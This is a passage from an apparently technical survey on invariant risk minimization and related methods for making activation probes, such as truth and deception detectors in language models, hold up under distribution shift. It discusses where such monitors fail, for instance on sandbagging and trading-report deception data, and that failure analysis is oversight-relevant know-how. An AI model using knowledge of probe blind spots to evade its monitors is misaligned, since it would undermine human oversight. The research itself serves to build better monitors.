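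In the Gaussian model, the log-odds are linear in the features, so IRM's check of whether a rescaled score would do better is enough to detect a confounder. With other data, that check can miss a confounder, even if there is only one, and no matter how many environments are used.

Kamath and colleagues show this with the same two bits, loss and new environment as before, but different error rates. The bit "true" disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The bit "as instructed" disagrees with it 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other.

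| Predictor | Weight on "true" | Weight on "as instructed" | Loss at 20% | Loss at 25% | Loss at 90% (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear form of IRM | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The linear form, which IRMv1 approximates, produces a predictor that relies on the confounder more than the one from ordinary training does. Increasing the IRMv1 penalty moves the solution smoothly from the ordinary predictor to this worse one.

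A short derivation, which Kamath and colleagues credit to Léon Bottou, explains why. Write the predictor as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is "true" and x₂ is "as instructed". Let a = 1 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.8 be the correlation of "true" with the label, and let b be the correlation of "as instructed" with the label, which is 0.6 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. The gradient condition is then

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab = w₁a + w₂b.

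The intended solution sets w₂ = 0, which gives w₁ = 0.8 and satisfies the condition for both values of b. But the terms containing b also cancel when 2w₁a = 1. Setting w₁ = 1/(2a) = 0.625 removes b from the equation, and the remaining terms give w₂ = ±0.331. These predictors satisfy the condition in every environment of this kind, so adding more such environments cannot rule them out.

Ideal IRM does reject the false solution, because it requires the average label at each score to be the same in every environment. When "true" is +1 and "as instructed" is −1, the false solution predicts 0.29, which is too low in both environments, where the average labels are 0.38 and 0.50. When both bits are +1, it predicts 0.96, which is too high, since the averages are 0.95 and 0.93. The linear form checks only whether multiplying all scores by the same number would improve the predictions, and in that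 check the two errors cancel exactly.

More training environments would help only by changing which permitted solution has the lowest loss. The linear form still gives the false solution as long as "as instructed" has an error rate below 28% in every environment. It gives the correct one if the average error rate is between 29% and 71%, which is close to balancing the data.

The false solution exists only when the concept signal is strong. The formula for w₂ requires a² > ½, so the error rate for "true" must be below 14.6%. The earlier example worked because its error rate, 25%, was above this limit. Under logistic loss, the problem appears when the error rate is below 7.7%. A truth direction good enough for monitoring would have an error rate in this range.

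The higher loss matters less for a monitor that only ranks answers. Ordinary training and the linear form rank the four combinations of bits in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 0.828 in the new environment, compared with 0.900 for ideal IRM. The penalty makes the probe's confidence worse without improving its ranking. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on colored digits with these error rates, IRMv1 and ordinary training also performed about equally.

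Ideal IRM can also select the less reliable of two invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues describe a family of environments with two features that both have a stable link to the label. A predictor based on the first feature has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. A predictor based on the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second predictor, even though its loss can approach 0.5 in other environments, which is no better than always predicting 0.

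### How many examples per environment

The results so far assume unlimited data from each environment. With finite samples, exact invariance is too strict. Kamath and colleagues took three two-bit environments in which the linear form works and changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling noise. The only predictor they then found to satisfy the exact constraints was the constant 0. IRMv1 tolerates such noise if the penalty is moderate, but its predictor also collapses to 0 as the penalty grows. The right penalty strength therefore depends on the amount of data.

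Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared how many examples each method needs. If only the mix of inputs changes between environments and the label given the full input stays the same, both methods approach the same correct predictor at about the same rate, and there is no reason to prefer IRM. If a confounder is involved, ordinary training stays biased however much data it has. IRM gets within a squared distance ε of the right weights once the number of examples exceeds

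(16L⁴/ε²)·log(2|H|/δ)

where L bounds the gradient of the loss, |H| is the number of candidate probes and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Halving the distance to the right weights reduces ε to a quarter, so by this bound it takes sixteen times as many examples. The guarantee also assumes sufficiently varied environments. If the label depends on the invariant features through a polynomial of degree p, the number of environments has to grow like nᵖ, where n is the dimension of the input.

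Ahuja and colleagues tested these predictions on four versions of colored digits with 1,000 to 60,000 training examples. IRM beat ordinary training on the three versions in which color carried information about the label beyond what the shape provided. In one of these, a hidden variable influenced both color and label, and IRM was barely better than guessing, with an error rate of 0.45 compared with 0.7 for ordinary training. In the fourth version, the correlation came from selecting images, and neither method won consistently. The shape completely determined the label in that version, so color added nothing once the shape was known. IRMv1 did help in the text experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues, which also used selection, probably because their texts did not determine the labels as completely.

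### Probes that fit every training point

Activation probes usually have more dimensions than examples, so they can fit almost any labels perfectly. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that such perfect fitting, called interpolation, can make invariance impossible, although it is often harmless in ordinary machine learning.

Their model has two environments, and each example is

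x = y(μ_c + θμ_s) + noise,

where μ_c is the concept direction, μ_s is an orthogonal confounder direction, and θ is the strength of the confounder. It is 1 in the first environment and θ₂ in the second, and it could be anything from −1 to 1 in deployment. The theorem describes settings with many more dimensions than examples in which three things are true, each with probability at least 99%. A two-stage method learns a classifier with an error rate as low as desired for every θ. The average of the vectors yx, which is half the difference of class means when the classes are balanced, fits every training point. And any classifier that fits every training point with a chosen minimum margin has an error rate of at least 50% for some θ, whatever objective produced it.

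The reason is that in very high dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are almost orthogonal, and together they are much larger than the signal. Roughly speaking, a classifier can only classify a training example correctly by including a positive amount of that example's own vector yx. Each such vector also contains the confounder, so if θ is 1 in the first environment and ½ in the second, every example adds to the weight on μ_s. A classifier that ignores the confounder also fits the training data, but the learner cannot distinguish it from the many others that fit equally well.

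The two-stage method gives up on fitting every point. It averages yx separately in each environment, which gives approximately

w₁ = μ_c + μ_s and w₂ = μ_c + ½μ_s.

Then it uses held-out examples to choose how to combine the two scores, subject to an invariance constraint. Here w₂ − ½w₁ = ½μ_c, so the confounder cancels. This combination gives the first environment's training examples a negative weight, and it can misclassify some of them while working well on new data. The second stage fits only two numbers under the constraint, so it cannot overfit.

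IRMv1 offers little protection against interpolation because its penalty vanishes too. Once every training example has a large score of the correct sign, the penalty is close to zero in all environments, whichever features the probe uses. For a positive example with a score of 10, the term s(σ(s) − t) is about −0.0005. Wald and colleagues also prove that IRMv1 is biased towards large margins on separable data.

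In their simulations, with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRMv1, V-REx and three other methods improved on ordinary training when the dimension was low. As the dimension grew, these methods began to fit the training data perfectly and lost their advantage, while the two-stage method continued to work. A test on pictures of water birds and land birds is closer to probing because it fitted a logistic regression to features from a frozen image network. A penalty on unequal error rates worked up to about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit the training data perfectly, and had no effect beyond that. In the two-stage version, the same penalty reduced the gap by about 20% on average at every dimension.

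The theorem shows only that bad settings exist, and it generally requires the confounder to be sufficiently stronger than the concept. It also restricts θ₂, which must be above about −0.01 with 350 examples in each environment and the largest margin the theorem allows. The result therefore doesn't apply when the confounder's link to the label is clearly reversed in the second environment, as in Jayabahu's rival conversations. This fits the earlier evidence that examples with a reversed correlation are more useful than examples where it is merely weaker.

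A developer can reduce the risk by regularizing until the probe no longer fits every training point, projecting activations to fewer dimensions before fitting, or fitting one probe per environment and combining their scores on held-out data. Checking the training error first is useful when comparing IRM with ordinary training on activations, because the comparison provides little evidence about invariance if both probes fit the training data perfectly.

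### Guarantees that ask for less

Some results are more encouraging, because they assume more about the environments or aim for less.

For ideal IRM on inputs with finitely many values, Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two environments reveal all the invariances, provided the probabilities vary smoothly (precisely, as analytic functions) with the environment's parameters. There are only finitely many ways to group a finite set of inputs, and a wrong grouping will almost never appear invariant across both environments by coincidence. Activations take continuous values, so a linear probe has infinitely many possible directions, and some will match across environments by coincidence, as o + b did. For continuous inputs, the proof needs a continuum of training environments.

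Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, drop the assumptions of linearity and normal distributions. They prove that ideal IRM minimizes the worst-case loss over all environments if:

1. every relation that is invariant in the training environments is invariant in all environments,
2. the training environments together cover all values of the invariant features,
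3. the representation has at least as many dimensions as those features, and
4. the label's distribution changes continuously with them.

For classification, the last condition is instead that the invariant features must leave some uncertainty about the label. The first condition matters most because it assumes that no false solution like o + b has survived training, which is what a developer needs to find out. Toyota and Fukumizu leave open which training environments would guarantee this condition in their setting. They also assume that the IRM problem has been solved exactly, so the theorem does not cover IRMv1.

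*Weighted Risk Invariance* addresses the trouble V-REx has with environments of unequal difficulty. Suppose a truth probe has a loss of 0.1 on arithmetic and 0.5 on role-plays. If one environment is 80% arithmetic and the other 20%, its average losses are 0.18 and 0.42, and V-REx would treat it as unstable. The remedy is to weight each example by how common its invariant features are in the other environment. The weighted losses are then

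0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.096

in both environments. In a linear regression model, a predictor with equal weighted losses provably ignores the confounders, but again only if environments outnumber confounder dimensions. The weights also depend on the invariant features, which are what the method is trying to find, so in practice it has to estimate both together.

Wald and colleagues cite iterative feature matching, a method whose guarantee requires only logarithmically many environments. Like the two-stage method, it projects the data to fewer dimensions before fitting a classifier. The linear threshold is therefore specific to IRM and its relatives, and other algorithms may need far fewer environments. However, the guarantee for iterative feature matching assumes unlimited data, so it does not cover interpolation.

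The smallest requirement comes from Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*. They treat a concept as a direction a in a hidden space and ask when data determine it. Each environment is a filtered version of one base dataset, which keeps examples whose value a·z is close to some number b. If p(z) is the base distribution and q is a normal density centered on zero, the filtered distribution is proportional to

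p(z)·q(b − a·z).

For n one-dimensional concepts, n + 2 datasets, including the base dataset, are typically enough, regardless of how many dimensions the hidden space has. Five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional space would typically require seven datasets, while earlier guarantees would require about 1,000. The filters must be diverse. For example, for every pair of concepts, some dataset must filter on one and not the other.

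The number is so small because the filter depends only on the concept. The base data may contain any correlation between truth and obedience, but the density ratio between a filtered dataset and the base depends on z only through a·z. A classifier of the right form that distinguishes the two datasets can therefore recover the direction without an invariance penalty. Real labelled data may not meet this condition. If a developer collects lies by prompting a model to disobey, the filter acts on obedience as well as truth, and the theorem would identify whatever combination the filter used. The theorem also leaves the scale and order of the concepts undetermined, so someone still has to work out which recovered direction represents truth.

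Rajendran and colleagues confirmed the theory on synthetic data with up to four concepts in eight dimensions. For LLaMA 7B, they assumed that truth is a linear concept and steered the model towards it. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for an earlier method that adds the mean difference between true and false answers. They found a small improvement in steering but did not test whether three datasets identify a truth direction.

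### What the threshold means for activations

The table shows how many environments each guarantee requires when truth occupies one dimension and confounders could occupy all the others. The first column of numbers uses the full width of Qwen2.5 7B. The second uses 100 dimensions, because the reported effective dimensions of activations (the number of directions that hold most of the variation) are under 100.

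| Guarantee | Environments required | With 3,584 dimensions | With 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues, linear, single output | 2d − 1 | 7,167 | 199 |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, linear | more than d_e | 3,584 | 100 |
| *Weighted Risk Invariance*, linear regression | more than d_e | 3,584 | 100 |
| Ahuja and colleagues, polynomial of degree 2 | order of d² | about 13 million | about 10,000 |
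| Rajendran and colleagues, one concept | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The estimate of 100 environments could be too low, because effective dimension measures variance, and a confounder can lie in a low-variance direction that logistic regression can still weight heavily. The true requirement could also be much lower than 100, because many of the 100 directions may have the same relation to truth in every context, or no relation at all.

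A hundred personas may not count as a hundred environments, because the equations v_e·(μ_e − μ₁) = 0 only help if the differences between means point in different directions and are large enough to measure. With 100 examples per class, the standard error of a class mean is a tenth of the feature's standard deviation, so two personas whose means differ by less than that give an equation that is mostly noise.

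IRMv1 succeeded in Grunenwald and colleagues' experiments with only two environments and 768-dimensional activations, but the task was easier than the one the theorems address. The test data reversed a single shortcut, whose strength had also varied in training, while the theorems require protection against every possible change in every environmental feature. If deployment can change only k confounder directions, the same counting argument requires k + 1 environments in which those directions vary independently. If the probe does not interpolate and the gradient penalty has no false solution, a developer with ten datasets could therefore hope to remove up to nine such directions, but would have no guarantee against a tenth.

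## Methods that search for shared directions inside language models

The theorems apply to idealized data, so they don't show how well a search for shared directions works on real activations. Few researchers have tried IRM on real activations. Most have built other methods, which split a direction into shared and context-specific parts, restrict the directions a probe can use, or look for parts of the model that respond similarly across prompt formats. Some of these methods clearly improve transfer, but the only one with results on deception doesn't compare environments.

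### Splitting a direction into shared and specific parts

Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE) is the method closest to invariant prediction. *Extracting Representations in LLMs Robust to Distribution Shifts*, a paper listed for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, introduces it. CARE represents a concept with one invariant direction, which captures what the concept has in common across environments, and further directions that capture how it varies in each environment. The researchers tested CARE on subject-verb agreement and the detection of harmful prompts. In the test datasets, the concept label correlated with an attribute of the environment, and the researchers varied the strength of that correlation.

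CARE reportedly performs robustly under distribution shift, both for reading the concept and for steering. A fitted CARE model is also supposed to show whether a concept has a unified representation or needs several directions, which proponents of invariance and sceptics dispute. However, the listing contains only an abstract, with no equations, scores or named competitors, so readers cannot judge how large the advantage is or whether an ordinary probe trained on balanced data would do as well.

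The missing algorithm matters because there are different ways to make such a split. Suppose the difference of means is (1, 4) in one environment and (1, −2) in another, where the first coordinate responds to falsehood and the second to disobedience. Averaging gives a shared direction of (1, 1) and environment-specific parts of (0, 3) and (0, −3). Only the (1, 0) component is the same in both environments, so averaging weakens the disobedience confounder but doesn't remove it.

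*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) also includes the environment in the model, letting it affect the label directly, estimating that effect and then averaging over it. This could suit a lie detector if the same score meant different odds of lying in different contexts, because no invariant predictor would then use all the available information.

### Choosing components before fitting the probe

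Yoo and Skapars restrict the directions a probe can use. They start from their role-play probe for Llama 3.1 8B, which did much worse on the trading report and on sandbagging than probes trained on those datasets. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the activations vary along them. Yoo and Skapars computed the first 100 components of the role-play activations at layer 15, then searched for a subset on which a probe would transfer:

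1. Start with no components.
2. For each remaining component, add it to the current set, fit a logistic regression to the role-play data on that set, and measure its AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset.
3. Keep the component that raises the AUROC most.
4. Stop when no component raises it by more than 0.001.

The probe's weights are fit on the role-play data alone, using only components selected with labels from the target dataset. On held-out target examples, this probe performed nearly as well as one trained on the target dataset, with an average of only 15 components for the trading report and 14 for sandbagging. The role-play data therefore contained enough information to fit a good detector once the misleading components were excluded.

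A deployed monitor has no target labels, so Yoo and Skapars also used GPT-5-mini to choose components. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No rating exceeded 6. They ran this process twice and used the 19 components rated 6 both times as the probe's inputs.

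| Inputs to the role-play probe | Target labels | Trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | no | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by target AUROC | yes | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Components chosen from descriptions | no | 0.881 | 0.662 |

On the trading report, the descriptions close (0.881 − 0.706)/(0.929 − 0.706) = 78% of the gap. On sandbagging they close only 25%.

Part of the gain could come from using fewer dimensions. The role-play dataset had 231 examples after Yoo and Skapars removed the ambiguous responses, while the activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the original probe could easily fit every training point. But a probe on the 19 components with the highest variance did much worse than the one on the 19 chosen from descriptions, so the choice of components matters too.

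Simple statistics did not identify the right components. The components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred about as badly as the full activation. Those with the largest weights in a probe trained on the target dataset worked well for the trading report but fell below chance on sandbagging. One possible reason is that a component can separate honest from deceptive answers in both datasets but with opposite signs, so its weight from the role-plays would have the wrong sign for the target dataset.

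The method uses the language model's outside knowledge about which contrasts are superficial. This makes it more like balancing than like IRM, since something has to recognize the confounder, although nobody has to collect new data. The descriptions are fallible. One component, which contrasts denying or deflecting with providing details, got a 6. Another, which contrasts talk of medical leave with talk of project status, got a 3, yet the search with target labels chose it for both the trading report and sandbagging. The evidence also comes from one model, one training dataset and three targets, only two of which were informative because the original probe already did well on the third, the request to confirm.

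Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, remove a direction instead of selecting some. Their goal is to detect hallucinations, meaning false answers that a model presents as facts. If q represents the question and a the answer, the part of the answer perpendicular to the question is

a − (a·q/‖q‖²)q.

A probe on this part alone transferred best to other domains. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it improved on the best competing activation-based detector by up to 21%. A probe that also received the question did better within the training domain, the same trade-off as in the two-bit example. The method doesn't need several environments or target labels, but it only removes confounders that lie along the question's direction.

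A monitor usually has unlabelled activations from deployment. *TruthPrInt* (2025) uses them for models that describe images. It finds one set of main directions in the training activations and another in the deployment activations, then aligns them so that the projected data have similar distributions. This could backfire if lies are common in training and rare in deployment, because activations would then be distributed differently along a correct truth direction in the two datasets.

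### Stability without concept labels

Other methods look for stable directions before anyone specifies a concept. Norman and Meir (2025), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective*, adapt PCA to two environments. Their principal invariant component analysis (PICA) works as follows:

1. Subtract each environment's mean from its data, and compute the covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂.
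2. Find all the directions u that satisfy (Σ₁ − Σ₂)u = 0.
3. Among these, choose the unit vector with the largest uᵀ(Σ₁ + Σ₂)u.

The second step removes directions along which the environments differ in variance or covariance, and the third keeps as much of the remaining variation as possible.

In the PICA demonstration, a stable signal with variance 1 moves the data along (1, 1, 1), and an unstable signal moves it along (1, 1, −1), with variance 10 in one environment and 2 in the other. Ordinary PCA on the pooled data, centered in the same way, would return approximately (1, 1, −0.88), along which the variance is about 30 in the first environment and 6 in the second. PICA requires its direction to be perpendicular to (1, 1, −1), so it returns (1, 1, 2)/√6, along which the variance is 2.7 in both environments.

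Even here, the scores aren't fully stable, because the environments' means differ by (0, 0, 5). This shifts the scores along PICA's direction by 4.1, or about 2.5 standard deviations. A monitor with a fixed threshold would need enough unlabelled data from each new environment to estimate that environment's mean and subtract it.

PICA could also discard a truth direction that IRM would keep. Suppose a coordinate has mean +1 for true answers and −1 for lies, with variance 1 within each class. Its total variance is 2 in an environment where half the answers are lies, but 1.36 in one where a tenth are. PICA requires equal variance in both environments, so it would reject this coordinate even though its relation to truth is the same in both.

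Norman and Meir treat (Σ₁ − Σ₂)u = 0 as equivalent to equal variance along u, which is correct in their model because the variance of every unstable signal rises or falls together. With two confounders, the conditions can differ. If one confounder's variance rises by 3 and the other's falls by 3, the variance along their sum stays the same, so a method that only compares variances would accept the sum. PICA's stricter condition rejects it. The sum of obedience and brevity passed the IRM constraint in the earlier example in a similar way. On real activations, two estimated covariance matrices almost never agree exactly along any direction, so PICA's condition would need a tolerance.

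Norman and Meir demonstrated PICA on synthetic data and developed a neural-network version for images. When a digit image had a white square in an unfamiliar corner, the neural-network version could convert the image to match a familiar environment, but it failed for blue digits after training on red and green ones. Neither method has results on language models.

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, do work with language-model activations. They take an input such as "What is the official language of France?" and write paraphrases, along with edits that change the meaning, such as a question about France's currency. Let S_same be the average of ΔΔᵀ over the changes Δ in activation that the paraphrases cause, and S_diff the same average for the edits that change the meaning. They look for directions v with a large ratio

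vᵀS_diff v / vᵀS_same v.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a generalized eigenvalue problem,

S_diff v = λ(S_same + εI)v,

where the small number ε prevents division by zero. The solutions with the largest λ define a subspace that responds to meaning but not to wording. Ordinary PCA can choose differently. If changes of meaning have variance 4 along one coordinate and 9 along another, PCA prefers the second. If paraphrases have variance 0.5 along the first and 9 along the second, the ratios are 8 and 1, and the first wins.

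To test whether the subspace affects behavior, Dasgupta and colleagues replaced the part of one input's activation that lies in the subspace with the same part from another input. They measured the change in next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. Across nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, the divergence was 0.034 to 0.052 when the other input was a paraphrase, 0.337 to 0.427 when it had a different meaning but came from the same group, and at least 0.974 when it came from another group. These differences are large, but swapping the rest of the activation also changed the output, even between paraphrases, so the split between meaning and wording is incomplete.

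The subspaces are also local. Dasgupta and colleagues fitted a separate one around each of 1,400 inputs, using ten paraphrases and ten meaning-changing edits per input, and they don't claim that any single subspace works everywhere. Ten paraphrases span at most ten of several thousand dimensions. In all other dimensions the denominator is just ε, so a direction can score highly merely because none of the paraphrases moved along it.

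A developer could adapt the ratio to a single concept by making changes that leave the concept alone, such as a new persona or instruction. If d is the difference of means between false and true answers and S_diff = ddᵀ, the solution is

v ∝ (S_same + εI)⁻¹d.

This is the refined difference of means introduced at the start, except that the covariance comes only from changes that should not affect the score. In the toy lie detector, d = (1, 4). Suppose that changing the instruction moves activations by ±4, only along the second coordinate. With ε = 1, the direction becomes (1, 4/17) ≈ (1, 0.24), and its AUROC in the new environment rises from 0 to 0.75, the same as for (1, 0). The developer doesn't need labels for these changes, but must think to vary the instruction.

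*Invariant Atoms* (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026) tries to replace the many local subspaces with one set of directions for all inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues' method finds a subspace, but infinitely many sets of axes span the same subspace. Ahtesham and Zhong therefore look for a set of directions in which only a few are needed to reconstruct each change of meaning, and which respond as little as possible to paraphrases. The input can rescale these directions but not rotate them. They report that the directions generalize to new inputs and unfamiliar styles of paraphrase. Someone would still have to determine which directions, if any, correspond to truth or harm.

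### Function vectors and concept vectors

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compare the parts of a model that carry a stable concept with the parts that drive its behavior. They studied seven relations between words, including antonyms, translation, and cause and effect. Each prompt gave a few example pairs and asked the model to complete another. The prompts were open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, or multiple-choice questions in English.

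They gave two scores to every attention head, a component that moves information between tokens and adds its output to the residual stream. The first score measured causal effect. They mismatched the example pairs in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer increased. The second score measured invariance. They computed the cosine similarity of the head's outputs for every pair of prompts, then used rank correlation to check whether prompts with the same relation produced more similar outputs regardless of format.

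A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest causal scores, and a concept vector is the same sum for the heads with the highest invariance scores. In all four models, which had 7 to 72 billion parameters, the two lists had no top-five heads in common. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors grouped mostly by relation, although they kept some information about prompt format.

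For the steering tests, Opiełka and colleagues mixed examples of one relation with English-to-French translations in the same prompt. In one antonym prompt ending with "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token's probability rose by the most percentage points after steering.

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
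|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards a French antonym, and the one from multiple-choice prompts pushed it towards the punctuation of an answer option. The concept vector produced the English antonym every time. Results over all prompts were similar. Function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when they didn't. In another test, concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards Spanish antonyms in a Spanish prompt, so they don't simply encode "English antonym".

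But concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. They seem able to strengthen a relation that is already present but not to introduce one. When Opiełka and colleagues repeated the causal test with the intact prompt in one format and the broken prompt in another, it still identified several of the function-vector heads but none of the concept-vector heads.

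The stable heads could be the better choice for a monitor, which only reads activations, despite their weak causal effect. Invariance alone is a poor basis for choosing heads for steering. The evidence for stability is weaker because Opiełka and colleagues selected the heads using prompts in all the main formats, and chose the number of heads and the steering strength by average performance across formats. The main comparison therefore doesn't show how concept vectors would do in a format that wasn't used to select them. Relations between words may also behave differently from concepts such as truth or harm.

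### Many steering vectors can have the same effect

Successful steering might seem to confirm that a direction represents the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that it can't, because many different directions have the same effect. For a small steering strength α, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

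αJv,

where v is the steering vector and the matrix J contains the derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activation. If some other vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

and the same holds for v plus any multiple of v₀. Infinitely many vectors therefore produce the same outputs, and no behavioral test can distinguish them. For example, if the output depended only on the first of two coordinates, steering with (1, 0) and (1, 4) would look identical.

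The argument requires such a v₀ to exist, and because J depends on the prompt, the same v₀ would have to work for every prompt in the test. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated that activations in the 4,096-dimensional Llama 3.1 8B vary substantially in only 57 to 63 directions, but they acknowledge that this isn't a measurement of J. Suppose J had rank 60 for each prompt. If the model's output depended on unrelated directions for different prompts, 69 prompts would be enough to rule out any common v₀, but if it depended on the same 60 directions for all of them, no number of prompts would be enough. Varied environments therefore help only if the output depends on different directions in them.

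Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B towards five traits, including truthfulness and politeness, and used separate classifiers to rate the outputs. Adding a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector changed the ratings little, with an average effect size of 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Values below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible.

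The outputs themselves differed. Steering Llama towards truthfulness moved its raw output scores by a distance of 206, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 121. For Qwen, the distances were 113 and 118. The classifiers did not detect these changes, so the experiments show that many vectors get similar ratings, a weaker result than the theorem's exact equivalence. In another comparison, two sentiment vectors for Llama had a cosine of −0.54 but similar ratings. Both may have worked equally well, or neither may have changed the ratings much.

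The result applies to steering, so probes may still find a stable direction. It is also compatible with the theorem by Rajendran and colleagues, which identifies concepts from several suitably filtered datasets instead of from the model's outputs. But probes have a similar ambiguity. If the training activations don't vary along some direction, adding it to the probe's weights doesn't change how the probe ranks those activations, but it could completely change the ranking in a new environment where activations do vary along that direction.

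### Which methods test for invariance

The table compares what each method treats as a sign of stability and what data it needs from the setting where it will be used.

| Method | Invariance criterion | Needed from the target setting |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | direction shared across environments | not specified in the abstract |
| Yoo and Skapars, search by AUROC | none | concept labels |
| Yoo and Skapars, descriptions | none | nothing |
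| Yao and colleagues | none, removes the question's direction | nothing |
| *TruthPrInt* | similar distributions after projection | unlabelled activations |
| PICA | equal covariance across environments | unlabelled data, to subtract the mean |
| Generalized eigenvectors | small response to paraphrases | paraphrases and edits of each input |
| Concept vectors | similar outputs across formats | in the main tests, prompts labelled by relation |

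None of these methods uses IRM's criterion. No published study appears to compare IRM with ordinary training on probes for truth, deception or harm in a large language model. The DistilBERT experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues come closest. Venkatesh and Kurapath list invariance objectives among the remedies they did not test. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, note that researchers designed IRM and similar methods mainly for classifying images and tables.

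A result from outside language modelling suggests that the comparison could show no difference. *CARE* (2026), an unrelated method with the same abbreviation, predicts people's intentions from their behavior. With a frozen encoder, adding only an IRM penalty left accuracy in a held-out environment unchanged at 0.765 and made the predicted probabilities less well calibrated.

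## Does one direction cover different domains, layers and tasks?

Negation is the simplest case in which a truth direction fails. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" separates true from false almost perfectly, but on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", it can rank nearly every false statement above every true one. Researchers understand the cause of this failure, and adding a second environment to the training data fixes it. It is less clear whether the same approach works for more varied kinds of truth and lying.

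### Negation as two environments

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. The general truth direction t_G separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P also separates them, but its sign flips when the statement is negated. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. An activation is then approximately

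μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the mean activation of its dataset.

In affirmative statements, p is always 1, so the last two terms merge into τ(t_G + t_P). A probe trained only on these statements cannot separate the two directions. Jayabahu's ally conversations have the same perfect aliasing, with the rivals corresponding to negated statements here.

For example, let t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. Half the difference between the class means is (1, 2) for affirmative statements and (1, −2) for negated ones. The average of these vectors is t_G, and half their difference is t_P. The table shows what a difference-of-means probe learns from different mixtures.

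| Share of negated statements in training | Direction | AUROC, affirmative | AUROC, negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (1, 2) | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 10% | (1, 1.6) | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 30% | (1, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 50% | (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe stays below chance on negated statements until they make up more than 37.5% of the training data. Given enough data, IRM would find (1, 0) with any mixture, because the second coordinate predicts the label with opposite signs in the two environments. With one confounder and two environments, the example meets the threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues derived.

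Bürger and colleagues subtracted each dataset's mean and then fit t_G and t_P to the known values of τ and p. They tested the resulting detector on 52 realistic scenarios in which the model produced the lies. An online summary of *Truth is Universal* gives an accuracy of 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search. The abstract of the conference version gives the detector's accuracy as 82%.

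Other results confirm that training on both polarities helps. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reviews published difference-of-means probes trained on statements about cities and their negations. On negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, the probes reached an accuracy of 0.96 in Llama 2 13B and 0.99 in Llama 2 70B, while a classifier that saw only the wording scored 0.50. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted Bürger and colleagues' model to Qwen3 32B with only 354 statements in each of four datasets. The resulting t_G had an AUROC of 1.0 within affirmative statements and within negated ones.

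Negated statements also help separate truth from probability. A comment on *How well do truth probes generalise* recommends them because a sentence such as "The city of Beijing is not in China" breaks the usual link between whether a statement is true and the probability the model assigns to its text.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested a much wider range of environments. They built datasets for five kinds of truth:

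- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as an inference from two premises
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, where the model judges whether a described action is wrong.

The first four have about 1,200 statements each, which Gemini 3 Pro generated, and the last has 4,000 examples from an existing dataset.

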